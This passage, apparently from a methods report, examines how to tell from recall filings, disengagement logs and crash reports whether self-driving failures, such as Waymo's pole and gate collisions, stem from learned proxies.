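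Several causes can also act together. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns the failure of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's Level 2 system, to detect that poor visibility had degraded its performance and to warn the driver. In a later request to Tesla, NHTSA gave glare, fog and airborne dust as examples of these conditions. Dust in front of a camera limits what it can sense, but the software that should notice the problem may be trained and could have learned a poor cue for a clear view.

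### Was the failing part trained?

Companies seldom state in their filings whether a failure came from a learned cue. Mention of retraining or new training data in the remedy would suggest that it did, while a list of numerical thresholds suggests that it didn't. The phrase "updated the software" fits either case.

A report's wording can suggest that a neural network was at fault without establishing it. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) attributes a defect in its ADS to "scenario-dependent constraints", under which the system may make inaccurate lateral maneuvers "with high confidence". Both neural networks and hand-written planners can calculate a confidence value, so on this wording alone, the entry should be "unknown".

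### The utility pole in Phoenix

The grade 1 crash report above concerns an empty Waymo car on its way to collect a passenger on May 21, 2024. Wessling (2024), in *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*, describes an alley with wooden poles on both sides, level with the road instead of on a curb. Yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles. The car hit one of the poles as it pulled over.

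Two days later NHTSA listed the crash as incident 31 in its investigation. The agency was concerned that several of the incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". That made the pole crash part of a grade 2 cluster, but a loose one. According to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025), Waymo dealt with collisions with gates and chains in a separate recall of more than 1,200 vehicles in May 2025. The separate recall suggests that the incidents did not all have the same cause.

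Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covered 672 vehicles, brought the case to grade 3. Waymo wrote that a car could hit a pole or similar permanent object if four conditions were all met.

One condition was that the pole stood within the boundaries of the road and the map had no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface. This is evidence of a map error. Waymo said that it updated the map to meet its own specifications, which implies that the old map didn't, and its spokesperson told Wessling's publication that the recall addressed "a mapping and software issue". Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, argues that the map contained no error, because the whole surface of the alley is drivable apart from the poles, and that the new edge is a workaround. Both could be right, since a map can show the pavement accurately and still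 not meet Waymo's specifications. The condition also suggests that Waymo's cars relied partly on mapped edges to keep away from poles. If engineers programmed the cars to do this, the edge was a designed proxy for a solid obstacle.

Another condition was that the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score". Waymo didn't define the term, but the score presumably estimates the harm from hitting an object. A sensing limit is unlikely, because the system had to detect something before it could score it. The score is also the most likely place for a learned proxy. For instance, a network might have learned to score objects by width, because most narrow things lying in a road are harmless.

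Koopman thinks the car correctly identified the pole. He speculates that the fault was simpler, with someone wrongly setting an "OK to hit" attribute for utility poles in general. That would be a hand-written error affecting every pole in every city. Waymo's wording fits slightly better with a score that varies from pole to pole, because it lists the low score as a condition that might or might not hold. This is weak evidence, and Waymo marked the cause of the defect "NR" (not reported).

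An older Waymo patent (Ferguson, Wendel and colleagues, 2019, *Patent 3031728 Summary*) describes a classifier that learns whether a car can drive over an object without damage. Its training labels can come from watching traffic. Objects that vehicles drove over count as drivable, and objects they slowed for or steered around count as not drivable. Drivers seldom have to swerve for a utility pole, so data of this kind might contain very few of them. But the inventors also suggest sending the classifier only objects whose size doesn't already settle the question, which would exclude utility poles. The patent is good evidence that engineers can train a score like this, but it is not evidence that the cars in Phoenix had a trained one.

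The pole also had to be in the car's intended path, for example while the car was pulling over. Every collision with a fixed object requires this, so the condition does little to show which explanation is right. A sound planner with a wrong damage score would choose such a path, and so would a planner that gave too much priority to pulling out of the way. Koopman suspects that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that pulling over exposed the fault.

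The remaining condition was that the pole stood near no other object that the car would have reacted to and avoided. If a trash can had stood beside the pole, the car would have steered around the can and missed the pole too. This condition is better evidence of masking, in which the car avoided some poles for reasons unrelated to the poles, than of a learned proxy. The car's path does change with the can and not with the pole, as it would if the can were a proxy. But a car has good reason to avoid a trash can whether or not a pole is nearby, and nothing suggests that training taught the system to treat cans as a sign of poles.

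Koopman's main criticism concerns how the low damage score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing until a crash exposed it. The four conditions help explain how the fault was masked. Wherever a mapped curb or a nearby object kept the car away from a pole, the car would have passed a test that checked only for collisions. This doesn't excuse the testing, because Waymo could have inspected the damage scores directly or simulated pullovers beside poles with no mapped edge. Koopman argues more broadly that validation has to cover every mode of operation, including pulling over.

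### Why the repair doesn't settle the cause

Waymo updated the software in all the affected cars between May 29 and June 3, 2024. It produced map updates between May 21 and June 4, and by June 6 every car was using the new map. To separate the two explanations, an outsider would need results from all four combinations of software and map:

| | Old map | New map |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | The car hit the pole | No result in the filing |
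| New software | No result in the filing | The whole fleet from June 6 |

If each of Waymo's four conditions was necessary, either change alone could have prevented the crash. The new map added the missing edge, and the new software may have corrected the score. If the fleet never hit another pole, either change could be the reason. Even a successful trial of the new software on the old map wouldn't reveal whether Waymo had retrained a network or corrected one number in a table.

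NHTSA closed its investigation of Waymo in July 2025 without further action, citing the recalls and its analysis of the data. By then the agency had 367 reports, 109 of them involving crashes, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. A regulator can reasonably close a case once the crashes stop, regardless of which change stopped them.

The pole crash is a grade 3 case because Waymo identified the conditions for failure. Whether the failing part was trained is marked "unknown". Waymo could raise the case to grade 4 by replaying the approach in simulation with the old software and map, first changing only the damage score, then only the road edge. If the low score came from a hand-set table, the official account would keep its grade, but the crash would no longer be a possible example of a learned proxy.

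## Searching the disengagement reports

California's disengagement files for 2022 and 2023 contain 14,778 entries, each with a company's own description of why automated driving stopped. Nearly all are grade 1 evidence at best. The goal of a search is to find the few that mention a context, such as glare or a construction zone, and to see whether similar errors recur in that context. The state replaced these reports in 2026, but the old files cover more than a decade of errors that test drivers caught.

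### Building one table from the yearly files

Each file runs from December 1 to November 30, so the 2023 file begins in December 2022. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, used three spreadsheets for that year: one for cars with a test driver, one for companies filing for the first time, and one for driverless cars. They were easy to merge because their columns matched. The early years take more work because companies used their own formats until the state updated its form in 2017. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, had to run text recognition on scanned pages and convert the illegible ones by hand. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes a cleaned version of the data for December 2017 to November 2019.

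It helps to check the totals against another published count. Ward counted 6,584 entries from 21 companies for 2023. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) counted 6,562 from 18 companies in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study for the US Department of Transportation. Ward and the study team may have merged different spreadsheets. The difference of 22 entries hardly affects a percentage, but it could be everything a small company filed.

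The next step is to separate the entries by whether the driver or the system ended automated driving. Drivers started 86% of the disengagements in the 2022 and 2023 files. When the system hands over control, it has usually detected a problem. A driver can catch an error that the software did not detect, so driver-started entries are the better place to look for learned proxies. They also include many takeovers out of caution, in which the software may have made no error.

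Published summaries are a poor substitute for doing this count. Khan and colleagues report that drivers started 75% of the disengagements in a 2020 study by Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, but Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, give 25% for the same study.

Disengagements labelled as planned need a separate group. Bosch and GM Cruise gave all their disengagements from 2014 to 2016 this label, but Banerjee and colleagues concluded that only the tests were planned and the disengagements happened naturally.

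### Coding the descriptions

Companies use the state's form to report the facts that caused a disengagement, but the form has no list of causes to choose from. Most companies reuse stock sentences. Khan and colleagues found only 542 distinct descriptions in the two years, about 4% of the number of entries. The quickest method is to code each distinct description once and record how often each company used it.

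Each description needs one code for the function that failed, if the company names one, and another for the context. Khan and colleagues used seven categories for the first code: localization (working out where the car is), perception, prediction, planning, control, system faults, and factors outside the driving system. The context matters more for finding proxies but is much harder to get. Only a few of the 2022 narratives described a driving scenario, such as a truck turning across several lanes.

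Two people should code the same sample without seeing each other's answers. Raw agreement is misleading when a code is rare, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of descriptions on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned codes at random, at their own usual rates. Suppose two coders read 100 distinct descriptions and each marks 10 as naming a context, with only 6 in common. They agree on these 6 and on the 86 that neither marked, so p_o is 0.92. By chance, both would mark 1% of the descriptions and both would leave 81% unmarked, so p_e is 0.82 and κ is about 0.56. Although the coders agreed on 92% of all the descriptions, they disagreed about 8 of the 14 that at least one of them marked.

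The sample should come from the distinct descriptions, because a few stock sentences dominate the full list. Khan and colleagues gave a language model, Google's Gemini Pro, examples from 2022 and had it sort the 2023 descriptions into their seven categories. It matched the human coding for 95% of all entries but for at most 78% of the distinct descriptions. It did well on sentences that companies repeated hundreds of times, and its errors were concentrated among the rarer ones, where a mention of an odd vehicle or glare is most likely to appear.

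The last step is to search for words that name a context, such as "glare", "shadow", "construction", "tow" or "trailer", and to read every hit in full. One template in the 2023 file ends with "Non-inclement weather, dry roads, no other factors involved", so a search for "weather" returns every entry that uses it, even though the template rules weather out. The same template may have distorted Ward's analysis. Before grouping the descriptions by topic, Ward's program deleted common words and anything that wasn't purely alphabetic, which removed "non-inclement" and "no" from this text but kept "weather" and "factors involved". Some of the disengagements in the group Ward named "Adverse Condition System Failures" may therefore have happened in fine weather. Khan and colleagues read the 2022 and 2023 descriptions by hand and found none that clearly gave weather as the cause.

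A search finds few useful reports. Khan and colleagues' category for outside factors covers construction zones, obstacles, unexpected road conditions and badly behaved road users. It has 202 entries in the two years, or 1.4% of those with a known cause.

Some descriptions show the direction of an error. In Ward's word counts for 2023, "pedal" appears 101 times among the distinct descriptions, apparently 65 times for the accelerator and 36 for the brake. A driver who presses the accelerator is usually correcting a car that is going too slowly. Either a car that brakes for a shadow or a cautious hand-written speed rule would produce entries like this.

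### What the entries contain

The first two entries in this table are from Ward and the others from Banerjee and colleagues. "Ego vehicle" means the test car itself.

| Company and year | Wording | What it indicates | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not named, 2023 | "Root cause: object, lane detection or other issue" | Perception, or something else | 1 |
| Not named, 2023 | "ego vehicle went into a fallback trajectory state immediately after engaging" | The car switched to a backup path, for no stated reason | 1 |
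| Nissan, 2016 | "The AV didn't see the lead vehicle" | Perception missed a vehicle | 1 |
| Waymo, 2016 | "Disengage for a recklessly behaving road user" | Another road user did something unexpected | 1 |
| Volkswagen, 2014 | "watchdog error" | A timer found that the software had stopped responding | None, because this is a rival explanation |

Nissan's entry is the most informative of these about a possible proxy because it identifies both a function and an object, but it leaves the cause open. The network may have depended on a cue that this vehicle lacked, such as lit brake lights. Low sun may have blinded the camera, or the tracker may have dropped a vehicle that the detector had found. Several such entries that all mentioned low sun would make a grade 2 cluster.

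A label such as "perception discrepancy" is even less informative. It identifies the function that failed but not the cue the system relied on, so a reader can't tell what to change in the scene to test for a proxy.

The label may not identify the right function either. Suppose the tracker supplies a poor velocity for the truck towed backwards, and the predictor then forecasts that the truck will move the wrong way. The company could reasonably file the error under perception or prediction.

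### Why the studies disagree

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from these reports. Banerjee and colleagues attributed most disengagements to machine learning, while Song and colleagues traced none of the disengagements in their crash sample to a system problem. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) examined instead whether anything had broken, in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*.

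| Study | Entries | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | 5,328, from September 2014 to November 2016 | Keyword matching | Machine learning caused 64% |
| Song and colleagues | 41 linked to crashes, from 2015 to 2019 | Reading by hand, alongside crash reports | None came from a perception, hardware or software problem |
| Fu and colleagues | More than 2,500, from 2021 | Sorting into faults and insufficiencies | Insufficiencies were five times as common as faults |
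| Khan and colleagues | 14,778, from 2022 and 2023 | Coding distinct descriptions by hand | Prediction 24%, planning 21%, perception 17%, system 17% |
| Ward | 6,584, from 2023 | Automatic grouping, then labelling by hand | 54% in a group for departures from safe behavior |

Much of the disagreement comes from the categories. Banerjee and colleagues, whose data covered 144 cars and 1,116,605 miles, built a dictionary of phrases from the reports. They gave each report entry the fault tag that shared the most keywords with it, and sorted the tags into machine learning, computer system and unknown. Their machine-learning category includes trouble with construction zones, emergency vehicles, rain, sun glare and reckless drivers, on the grounds that the software has to interpret them. It also includes poor planning decisions, although the companies had not disclosed their designs and many planners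 of that period were hand-written. The 64% is therefore weak evidence about trained components.

Song and colleagues studied 168 crashes, of which 41 involved a disengagement. They attributed 19 of the disengagements to the operator's precaution, 16 to reckless road users, 3 to unwanted movements by the car, 2 to planned tests and 1 to operator error. "Precaution" explains why the driver acted but not what the software was doing at the time. Banerjee and colleagues' rules would count the 16 cases with reckless road users as machine-learning failures, raising the share of disengagements classified that way from zero to 39% on the same evidence.

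A crash in Mountain View, California, shows how much the recorded cause of a disengagement depends on the company's wording. A Waymo prototype decided to yield to a pedestrian but did not stop. The test driver took over as a precaution, and a vehicle changing lanes behind the prototype rear-ended it. Banerjee and colleagues say the event could be logged as a "recklessly behaving road user", which puts the cause outside the car, or as "incorrect behavior prediction", which puts it in the software.

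Fu and colleagues counted a fault only where a company clearly reported one, such as a software or hardware failure. An insufficiency means the system worked as built but wasn't good enough for the situation. According to Khan and colleagues' account of the results, 69% of the disengagements were insufficiencies and 14% were faults, with the rest unclear or out of scope. A learned proxy would count as an insufficiency, but so would a wrong map or a weak sensor. The result therefore doesn't distinguish proxies from the main alternative explanations.

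Both studies of the 2023 file list incorrect prediction as a leading cause, mostly because of how one company, Apple, worded its entries. Apple filed 3,194 entries that year, and Khan and colleagues assigned 60% of them to prediction, or about 1,916 of the 1,980 prediction entries from all companies. Without Apple, prediction's share of the file falls from 30% to about 2%. Ward found 1,926 cases in which an incorrect prediction led to an unsatisfactory motion plan, and these are very probably almost the same set as Apple's prediction entries.

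Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Between 2022 and 2023, prediction rose from 25% to 60% of Apple's entries, while planning fell from 32% to 8%. Apple's software may have changed that much in a year, but Khan and colleagues also noticed that companies had changed the prompts their drivers used to describe disengagements, which could produce the same shift.

### How the threshold for taking over changes the count

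Each company had its own definition of a reportable takeover. Test drivers often had instructions to take over whenever in doubt. According to Khan and colleagues, Waymo simulated what would have happened without the takeover and disregarded cases where nothing bad would have followed.

The effect can be large. The first report from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, listed 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles, or one every 1,244 miles. Google also replayed takeovers in simulation and found 13 that would have ended in contact, according to techyes' *Google self driving car accidents driver disengagements*, a repost of a 2016 news story. If Google had reported only those 13, its rate would have been one every 32,600 miles, which is 26 times better for the same cars on the same roads.

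The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog's press release *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* compares companies' average miles per disengagement in 2025: 60,682 for Zoox, 19,234 for Waymo and 646 for Nuro. The group concludes that Nuro's technology is unproven. Differences in the companies' thresholds could account for much of the gap, though perhaps not all of it. Nuro's decline from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025 is better evidence of a problem, if the company kept its routes and instructions to drivers the same.

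Researchers still disagree about how useful these rates are. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the California data "one of the most reliable publicly available long-term sources" on the reliability of these systems. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that the data alone can't support comparisons between companies. A takeover is not a direct measure of danger, and companies drive different distances, in different conditions, with different rules for what to record. Dividing by mileage corrects only for the distances. Lin and colleagues have the stronger case on rankings, and the Google figures support it.

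The threshold can also mislead a search for proxies. If a company tells its drivers to take over near roadworks, its entries will cluster at roadworks even if its cars handle them well. A grade 2 cluster is more convincing if the descriptions report the same wrong behavior each time, or if the system started the disengagements itself.

Filtering by simulation has the opposite effect, because it removes errors that happened to be harmless. Suppose a test car is four seconds away from the path of the pickup towed backwards in the earlier example. By the time the car arrives, the pickup will be out of the way, 14 metres to the right of the centre of the lane. A simulation would show no contact, so the company could leave the takeover out of its report, even though the predicted direction of the pickup was wrong throughout.

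### What a takeover hides

Once a driver takes over, nobody can observe what the system would have done next. Nissan's car might have detected the lead vehicle a fraction of a second later and braked normally, or it might have hit that vehicle. A simulation can only estimate the outcome, because it has to assume how other road users would have reacted.

Fu and colleagues tried to fill this gap with 32 public videos of road tests, totaling a little over ten hours. They found 71 scenes in which the system made an error. In 62 of them (87%), they judged that a collision or another hazard could have followed if the driver had not intervened or if other road users had behaved differently. The second condition makes this a generous count, and people who post videos may prefer eventful drives. But many of the videos show the car's display beside the real road, so a viewer can see when the display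 omits something, such as a traffic light pole. A researcher can then note the lighting, the place and the object's appearance, which written entries seldom include.

Companies can learn more from their own driving data. *DRARL* (2025) describes a method that generates 1,000 possible future states for each nearby object and flags the object if its actual behavior had a probability below 0.01%. In one test with several parked and moving objects, the method identified a car that cut in and the moment it began to overtake. It might well flag the towed pickup too. To show that the predictor had relied on the direction the pickup faced, engineers would still have to change the pickup's heading and rerun the predictor.

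Outsiders can rarely recreate the scene for such a test. Ward cites Anderberg and Olsson, who tried to turn disengagement reports up to 2022 into simulated test scenarios. They found the reports very repetitive, and many entries had too little information to reconstruct what happened.

A promising entry is therefore worth matching with California's crash reports by company, date and vehicle, as Song and colleagues did. The crash report may describe the scene much more fully, as it did for the pedestrian in Mountain View. Matching also reveals missing entries, because some disengagements described in crash reports never appeared in the companies' disengagement reports.

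## Searching the crash reports and judging whether a cluster means anything

The federal crash files cover driving that California's disengagement reports left out, such as paid driverless service and testing in other states. The release that runs to August 2026 contains 3,773 ADS filings under the Standing General Order. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reduced these to 2,668 separate crashes on public roads. Usually another driver hit the automated car, often while it was stopped. A search for learned proxies has to filter out these crashes but keep the unusual low-speed collisions that are more likely to involve a misleading cue.

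### Screening the reports

NHTSA keeps reports filed since June 16, 2025 in one set of files and older ones in an archive, so a full search needs both. An updated report keeps its Report ID and gets a new Report Version. Jang kept only the latest version of each report, which cut the 3,773 filings to 3,336. Two companies can also report the same crash, and these duplicates can be found and removed because they share a Same Incident ID. Cruise and its owner General Motors filed such duplicates, as did Waymo and Transdev, the contractor that handles its test drivers. The ID failed to link only five pairs in Jang's data, though NHTSA warns that it can be wrong or absent when a report lacks a correct vehicle identification number.

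Duplicates are common enough to create false clusters. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 and ended with 977 incidents. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) applied clustering software to 2,703 ADS and Level 2 records. It cut the columns from 137 to 36 during data preparation but kept every row, so it may have counted some crashes more than once. Even NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), which opened the investigation of Waymo, lists 18 report numbers for 17 crashes because two reports describe the same crash.

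The second step is to confirm which system was driving. Companies sometimes labelled a Level 2 system as an ADS, or the reverse, and NHTSA is still correcting these entries. Jang dropped 83 reports because the files didn't confirm that the ADS was on, then found 174 more crashes in which the narrative indicated that it was off. Teoh and colleagues kept any crash in which a test driver took over at the last moment to avoid a collision. Their approach is better for a proxy search, since the software may have caused the emergency.

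A filter for driverless cars also needs care, because companies record the operator differently. Waymo enters "None", while Cruise entered a remote operator. When Jang selected only "None" for 2021 to 2024, 455 of the 456 crashes returned were Waymo's.

The next group is crashes in which another vehicle struck the automated car while it was stopped. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) presents NHTSA's classification of 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. The automated vehicle was stopped in about 60% of the crashes with the ADS engaged, and it was the vehicle in front in 97% of the 446 rear-end crashes involving light vehicles.

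These reports should go in a separate group, because a car that stops for a shadow can also get hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues looked at front-to-rear crashes that they thought people might report to the police. The automated car was the striking vehicle in about 6% of them but probably the main contributor in 13%. The most useful reports are those in which the car was slowing down or had stopped away from any signal, sign or queue. According to Wiacek, 9% of driverless cars rear-ended by another vehicle were decelerating at the time.

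The columns that record where each vehicle was damaged are a more reliable guide to which vehicle struck the other than the narratives, which companies write and whose wording can mislead. Jang had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, code the narratives. In 26 crashes the damage showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model coded it that way in only 7, even though its instructions were to ignore fault. Narratives also omit facts that the company entered elsewhere on the form. At least 20 of the 112 narratives for crashes with an airbag deployment never mentioned the airbag.

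The last step is to read the remaining narratives and group them by object and setting. There are currently few enough to do this by hand. Wiacek counted 144 light-vehicle crashes in which the front of the automated car hit something other than a moving vehicle, and 111 of these involved a stationary object or fell under "other". But Teoh and colleagues warn that coding every narrative by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow. A language model can do the first sort, but Jang's model classified the crash type correctly only 74% of the time, so a person should still read the unusual cases.

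The column for the object struck is too coarse to identify chains or gate arms. Waymo recorded a chain in Tempe, Arizona, as "Other, see Narrative" and a gate arm in Los Angeles as "Other Fixed Object". Finding both requires searching the narratives for words such as "chain", "gate", "arm" and "barrier".

Parking lots should stay in the search even though most crash studies remove them. Jang dropped 222 reports from parking lots. Teoh and colleagues excluded 88 incidents away from public roads and 76 that they didn't consider crashes, such as a parking gate's arm hitting the car. These exclusions make sense for a comparison with police records, which rarely cover private property, but they leave both datasets without much of the best-known cluster in the files.

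### Gates and chains

NHTSA opened its investigation of Waymo on May 13, 2024. Ten days later it sent the company a list of incidents that included seven collisions with gates or chains between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo then told the agency about nine more, dated February 28 to December 11, 2024. The table lists some of these reports and ten later ones, but it isn't a complete count.

| Waymo's report | Place and time of day | Speed | Event |
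|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Tempe, day | 2 mph | Hit a chain in a parking lot |
| February 2024 | Los Angeles, night | 8 mph | Hit an automatic gate that had started to close |
| April 2024 | Santa Monica, night | 4 mph | Turned into a parking lot and hit a chain |
| December 2024 | Los Angeles, day | 4 mph | Stopped for a barrier arm, followed another vehicle's opening, and the arm came down |
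| April 2025 | Atlanta, night | 5 mph | Followed a car through a barrier, and the arm came down |
| April 2025 | Phoenix, day | 5 mph | Hit a chain across a parking lot entrance |
| May 2025 | Tempe, night | 4 mph | Turned into a parking lot and hit a chain |
| June 2025 | Los Angeles, night | 2 mph | Hit a chain in a parking lot |
| June 2025 | Los Angeles, night | 7 mph | Turned into a parking lot and hit a chain |
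| June 2025 | Los Angeles, day | 1 mph | Stopped for a barrier arm, which opened and closed again before the car hit it |
| July 2025 | Los Angeles, night | 2 mph | Stopped for a closed barrier arm, then drove into it |
| September 2025 | Austin, day | 8 mph | Hit a chain at a parking lot exit |
| October 2025 | Tempe, day | 4 mph | Pulled forward while a gate was swinging towards it |
| November 2025 | Atlanta, night | 1 mph | Stopped for a closed gate, then moved forward as it swung open |

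Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers the 1,212 vehicles that carried the software, whether or not they hit anything. Waymo attributed the collisions to the way its system detected the barrier "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". The word "or" leaves open whether perception or a later part of the system failed. Waymo reported no more specific cause and described the remedy only as a software update. In its acknowledgement of the recall, NHTSA wrote only that the software may cause collisions with barriers.

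Waymo may have needed the "or" because the cluster seems to contain at least two problems. None of the seven chain reports in the table describes the car stopping first, so the car may have detected the chain late, poorly or not at all. In three of the four barrier-arm reports, the car had stopped for the closed arm, so it must have detected the arm, and the error came afterwards.

A learned proxy could explain either group. For the chains, a network might treat clear pavement between two posts as a sign of an open entrance, which it usually is. But a thin chain is also hard for any sensor to detect, or the system could have detected the chain and given it a low damage score, as with the utility pole in Phoenix. Four of the seven chain collisions happened at night, but businesses often hang chains after closing time, so a car would meet more of them at night even if it detected them equally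 well at all hours.

In the barrier-arm cases, the car may have treated a raised arm as a sign that it was allowed to go. This would be a context-bound cue, since many parking barriers open for one vehicle at a time. An engineer could also have written that rule by hand, instead of the system learning it. To separate the cue from permission to enter, someone would have to simulate the same raised arm at two barriers, one that stays open and one that closes after each vehicle.

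NHTSA was considering another rival explanation, that Waymo's map was out of date. In June 2024, it asked Waymo how it handles gated properties and how it limits the effect of traffic control devices that have moved since it mapped the area. NHTSA counted gates and chains among these devices. If a mapping car drove through an open entrance, the map might later lead a robotaxi into the same entrance when it was closed. Neither the recall filing nor the crash narratives describe what the map contained.

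The case is therefore grade 2. The recall confirms that the collisions form a real group but, unlike Waymo's filing on the pole, it doesn't identify a cue or set out the conditions for failure. Whether the failing part was trained is "unknown".

Waymo says it was already working on how its cars handled these barriers when the investigation began. It released the new software on November 7, 2024 and had it in every car by December 26, but its safety board didn't decide on a recall until May 1, 2025. NHTSA closed its investigation on July 25, 2025, as The Star reported. Only one of the 109 crashes in the file had caused an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. Between April and the end of the investigation, Waymo's cars hit at least six more chains and barrier arms. Waymo claimed only that the update had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of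 such collisions, so these six don't contradict it, but checking the claim requires knowing how many miles the cars drove.

### Rates and small counts

Lin and colleagues point out that crash counts, like disengagement counts, depend partly on how far and where a fleet drives. Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's driverless mileage at about 50 million from 2021 to 2024, with roughly 39 million of those miles in 2024. A fault that caused collisions at a constant rate per mile would therefore have produced most of them in 2024.

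Counts of rare events also vary by chance. If a failure happens at an average rate of r per mile, independently each time, the number of failures in n miles follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k failures is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, where λ = r × n

The expected number is λ, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ). This gives a limit on the rate when a fleet has had no failures at all. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

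e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

If a fleet drives 9 million miles without a certain failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure happens less than once every 3 million miles on average. This doesn't show that the failure is impossible, or even very rare.

Cruise supplied realistic numbers for this calculation after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. It spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and running simulations, then estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that its collision detection software could be involved in another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. The table applies both ends of that range to a fleet that drives 9 million miles, a figure chosen for illustration.

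| | One per 10 million miles | One per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in 9 million miles | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Chance of seeing none | 41% | 91% |
| Failure-free miles needed for a 95% upper bound this low | 30 million | 300 million |

So even at the worse rate, a fleet with this fault would have a 41% chance of a clean record. NHTSA noted in 2025 that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week. At that pace, 300 million miles would take almost three years, and Waymo would probably have changed the software many times by then.

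Observing one failure narrows down the failure rate little more than observing none. A single failure in 9 million miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with anything from one every 1.6 million miles to one every 360 million. But it proves that the failure can happen, which is often sufficient for a regulator to act. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes an investigation that the agency opened in January 2026 based on one crash report. When the agency opened an earlier case about a school bus, it inferred from one incident and Waymo's total mileage that similar incidents had probably already happened.

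### Did the gates and chains update work?

The same arithmetic can roughly test Waymo's claim about its update. Its cars had driven about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024 and, according to NHTSA, passed 100 million in July 2025, so the two periods cover about the same number of miles. The first had 16 known collisions with gates and chains, and the table above lists seven in the second.

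If the update had no effect, each of these 23 collisions would have been about equally likely to fall in either period. The chance of seven or fewer falling in the second period would then be about 5%, so a count that low is fairly good evidence of an improvement.

But the result depends on a complete count. If a full search found three more reports from the second period, the split would be 16 to 10, and the chance of a second figure that low would rise to 16%. The higher reporting threshold from June 16, 2025 may also have kept some minor chain strikes out of the second period. The 16 earlier collisions are the ones that NHTSA and Waymo chose to discuss, so there may have been others. The update probably helped, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

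The Poisson model may be wrong here because it assumes that collisions are independent, and Waymo cars running the same software share the same faults. If two cars hit the same chain, a researcher has found one bad entrance and should be cautious about counting the collisions as two separate pieces of evidence. The two chain collisions in Los Angeles in June 2025 could be an example, but the addresses are redacted in the public reports.

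### When a cluster is only chance

A reader who sorts reports into many groups will find some large ones by luck. Suppose 100 collisions fall at random into 50 combinations of object and setting, such as "chain, parking lot" or "bollard, alley". Each group gets two collisions on average. The chance that a particular group gets six or more is 1.7%, but the chance that at least one of the 50 does is 57%.

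The remedy is to define the group using one set of reports and then count the crashes that fit it in another. The gates and chains cluster does well on this test. NHTSA identified seven collisions, and Waymo's records then added nine more, though some of these happened over the same period as the first seven. The 2025 reports are a better check because they all came later. A group produced by chance would be very unlikely to keep growing like this, but repetition alone still leaves the case at grade 2.

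### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo and outside researchers have repeatedly found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas and years was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Jang cites an earlier comparison by Waymo's researchers over 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% lower.

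These are strong results about overall safety on the roads studied, but the collisions with gates and chains hardly appear in them. Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes include only one with a fixed object, although NHTSA and Waymo had identified 16 collisions with gates and chains in almost the same period. Most of the 16 were presumably too minor to be included, happened off public roads, or both. Waymo's public safety website is now even less likely to show them, because Waymo (2025) said in release notes that the site would focus on serious injuries, airbag deployments and crashes with any reported injury. None of the 16 collisions caused an injury, and airbags are unlikely to deploy at parking-lot speeds. Waymo still offers its results for police-reported crashes as a download.

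Injury figures are also a weak guide here because about half of the driverless cars that crash are empty, so the same driving error injures fewer people. Jang found that empty cars explained about 42% of the difference in how often someone was hurt between automated and human-driven crashes.

A dangerous proxy can cause crashes too rarely to noticeably change the overall crash rate. Suppose Waymo's software had a hidden fault that caused one extra police-reportable crash every 10 million miles. Its rate would rise from 1.28 to 1.38 per million miles, still 66% below the human rate. A system can be much safer than people overall and still fail in a situation that almost any person would handle, such as a chain across a driveway. Comparing the system's crash rate with the human rate does put an upper limit on how much harm all of its proxies together could be doing on those roads, but it can't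 rule out any particular proxy.

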